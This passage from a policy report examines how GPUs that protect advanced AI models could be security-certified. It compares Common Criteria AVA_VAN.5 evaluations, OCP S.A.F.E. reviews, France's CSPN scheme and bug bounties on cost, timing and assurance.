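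The US government has its own high-assurance certification, the NSA's Type 1, but ordinary commercial buyers cannot use Type 1 equipment. An American chip maker that wants an AVA_VAN.5 certificate will normally go to Europe, as Qualcomm did. The European laboratory and certification body then hold detailed records of how to attack the chip. That may be acceptable for a phone chip, but US officials could object if the chip protected the country's most capable AI models.

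Makers may also have to certify twice. The Commission's 2017 document reports that some European countries accepted FIPS validation for electronic-signature products, while others insisted on Common Criteria. But recognition agreements only set what governments have to accept, so an American AI company or the Pentagon could require a European AVA_VAN.5 certificate without any change to those agreements.

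### Keeping up with new GPUs

NVIDIA shipped confidential computing on the H100 in July 2023. A one-year evaluation starting then would have ended four months after NVIDIA announced the next generation, Blackwell, in March 2024. Eurosmart concedes that frequent changes and pressure to launch quickly reduce what evaluators can examine, and argues that no new scheme could remove this trade-off.

Starting the evaluation during design would avoid most of the delay. Bartsch estimates that an evaluation run alongside development ends only about a month after development does. The laboratory can read the circuit design and source code before the chip exists and tell the maker about weaknesses while they are still easy to fix. It still needs real chips to test laser and side-channel attacks. If one of those attacks succeeds just before launch, the maker has to delay the product or sell it without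 the certificate.

A late certificate can also be useful, because data centres keep using GPUs after newer ones appear. If an owner runs a GPU for five years from launch, a certificate issued after the first year covers the remaining four.

Reusing the same security core would shorten evaluation of later generations. If the first evaluation took 12 months and each reuse took 3 months, three generations would need 18 months of evaluation instead of 36. The saving would be smaller if each generation used a new manufacturing process.

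#### Finding enough evaluators

Qualcomm's certificates show that laboratories can test a small core inside an advanced chip, but those laboratories have much less experience with large accelerators. If a whole GPU took ten times as much testing as the SPU300, ten evaluators would need about 40 weeks, and they would have to understand GPU firmware as well as physical attacks.

GPU makers could help by sharing attack knowledge, as smartcard makers do. AMD and NVIDIA already cooperate on the Caliptra root of trust. Another model is GlobalPlatform's attack group, which O'Donoghue chairs. It is open to developers, laboratories and certification bodies, and each member can send at most two experts. The experts sign a non-disclosure agreement and work on a shared catalogue of hardware and software attacks.

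Such a group would also have to agree on how to score attacks that combine several flaws. O'Donoghue describes an attack on Qualcomm's phone enclave that used four vulnerabilities. Each scored only six to eight points for identification, which alone would not earn a rating. Adding the four scores gives 24 to 32 points, which could mean any rating from enhanced-basic to high, but this counts the same expert and equipment four times. Until laboratories agree on how to score such cases, two laboratories could give the same GPU different results.

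#### Showing the design to a laboratory

GPU makers and smartcard makers both guard their designs closely. Eurosmart, for example, wants certification bodies to publish only sanitised versions of security targets. Smartcard evaluators still read the confidential designs, and a GPU maker could give evaluators the same access without publishing anything.

Ruiloba Portilla lists a more private method, in which trusted software, possibly an AI agent, reviews source code inside an enclave and produces a signed result without exposing the code. This could reduce the number of people who see a design. But using it to evaluate an enclave would be partly circular, because the reviewers would be relying on the kind of protection they were supposed to test. It also could not replace testing the chip with physical attacks.

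### Lighter reviews and bug bounties

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, runs a review programme called S.A.F.E. *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program* includes GPUs and other accelerators among the devices whose firmware needs assurance. The programme also aims to reduce duplicate reviews, since several cloud companies might otherwise each commission one for the same device.

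NCC Group's *OCP SAFE How To* describes a process in which the reviewer starts with a threat model, examines the firmware and publishes a short report. When the firmware changes, the reviewer can assess just the changes, which suits GPU firmware much better than repeating a full evaluation. However, products do not pass or fail. The published report shows that a review took place, and the buyer has to decide whether any remaining weaknesses matter.

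The S.A.F.E. programme has already reached AI hardware. Microsoft reported that AMD was one of the first companies to prototype one of its short reports, for the MI300X GPU. IOActive (2026), which helped develop the programme and sells S.A.F.E. reviews, noted growing interest in it at an industry meeting in August.

S.A.F.E. reviews can also include physical attacks. The third level of scope in IOActive's (2026) review service covers parts such as the root of trust and long-term secrets. At this level, the reviewers ideally study the circuit design, measure side channels and try fault attacks. Smartcard laboratories use much the same methods, but S.A.F.E. sets no attack strength that the chip must resist. The full report stays confidential, so a buyer who sees only the short report may not know how close an attack came to succeeding.

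Until January 2026, S.A.F.E. also lacked a list of security features for makers to build. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a companion document from that month that sets requirements for each type of device. A maker can now design a device to those requirements and use a S.A.F.E. review to check whether it meets them.

France's CSPN scheme produces a certificate. Eurosmart describes it as a black-box evaluation against an attacker similar to the one in AVA_VAN.3. The tester gets little documentation and would have trouble finding a flaw like EUCLEAK.

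Bug bounties pay outsiders who report flaws. elsiejang1 suggests that policymakers ask hardware vendors how much they invest in bounties and external audits. A bounty can continue as long as a GPU is in use, and it may attract people with methods a laboratory has not considered. But nobody has to examine any particular part of the chip, so a lack of reports may mean only that nobody looked.

Hardware attacks are also expensive to attempt, and the reward is uncertain. Suppose a researcher works for two years at €100,000 a year and spends €40,000 on equipment, about what NinjaLab's bench and oscilloscope cost. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the researcher would need a bounty of €2.4 million to break even on average. A maker could lower that figure by lending out open samples or paying researchers for their time.

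| Option | Main advantage | What it gives up compared with AVA_VAN.5 |
|---|---|---|
| S.A.F.E. firmware review | Reviewers can check each update separately | Physical attacks, a pass mark and a certification body |
| S.A.F.E. with physical testing | Specialists attack the most sensitive parts of the chip | A required attack strength and a certification body |
| CSPN | Low cost, with a certificate at the end | Access to the design, and resistance to stronger attackers |
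| Bug bounty | Testing can continue throughout the product's life | Any assurance that someone has tested a given part |
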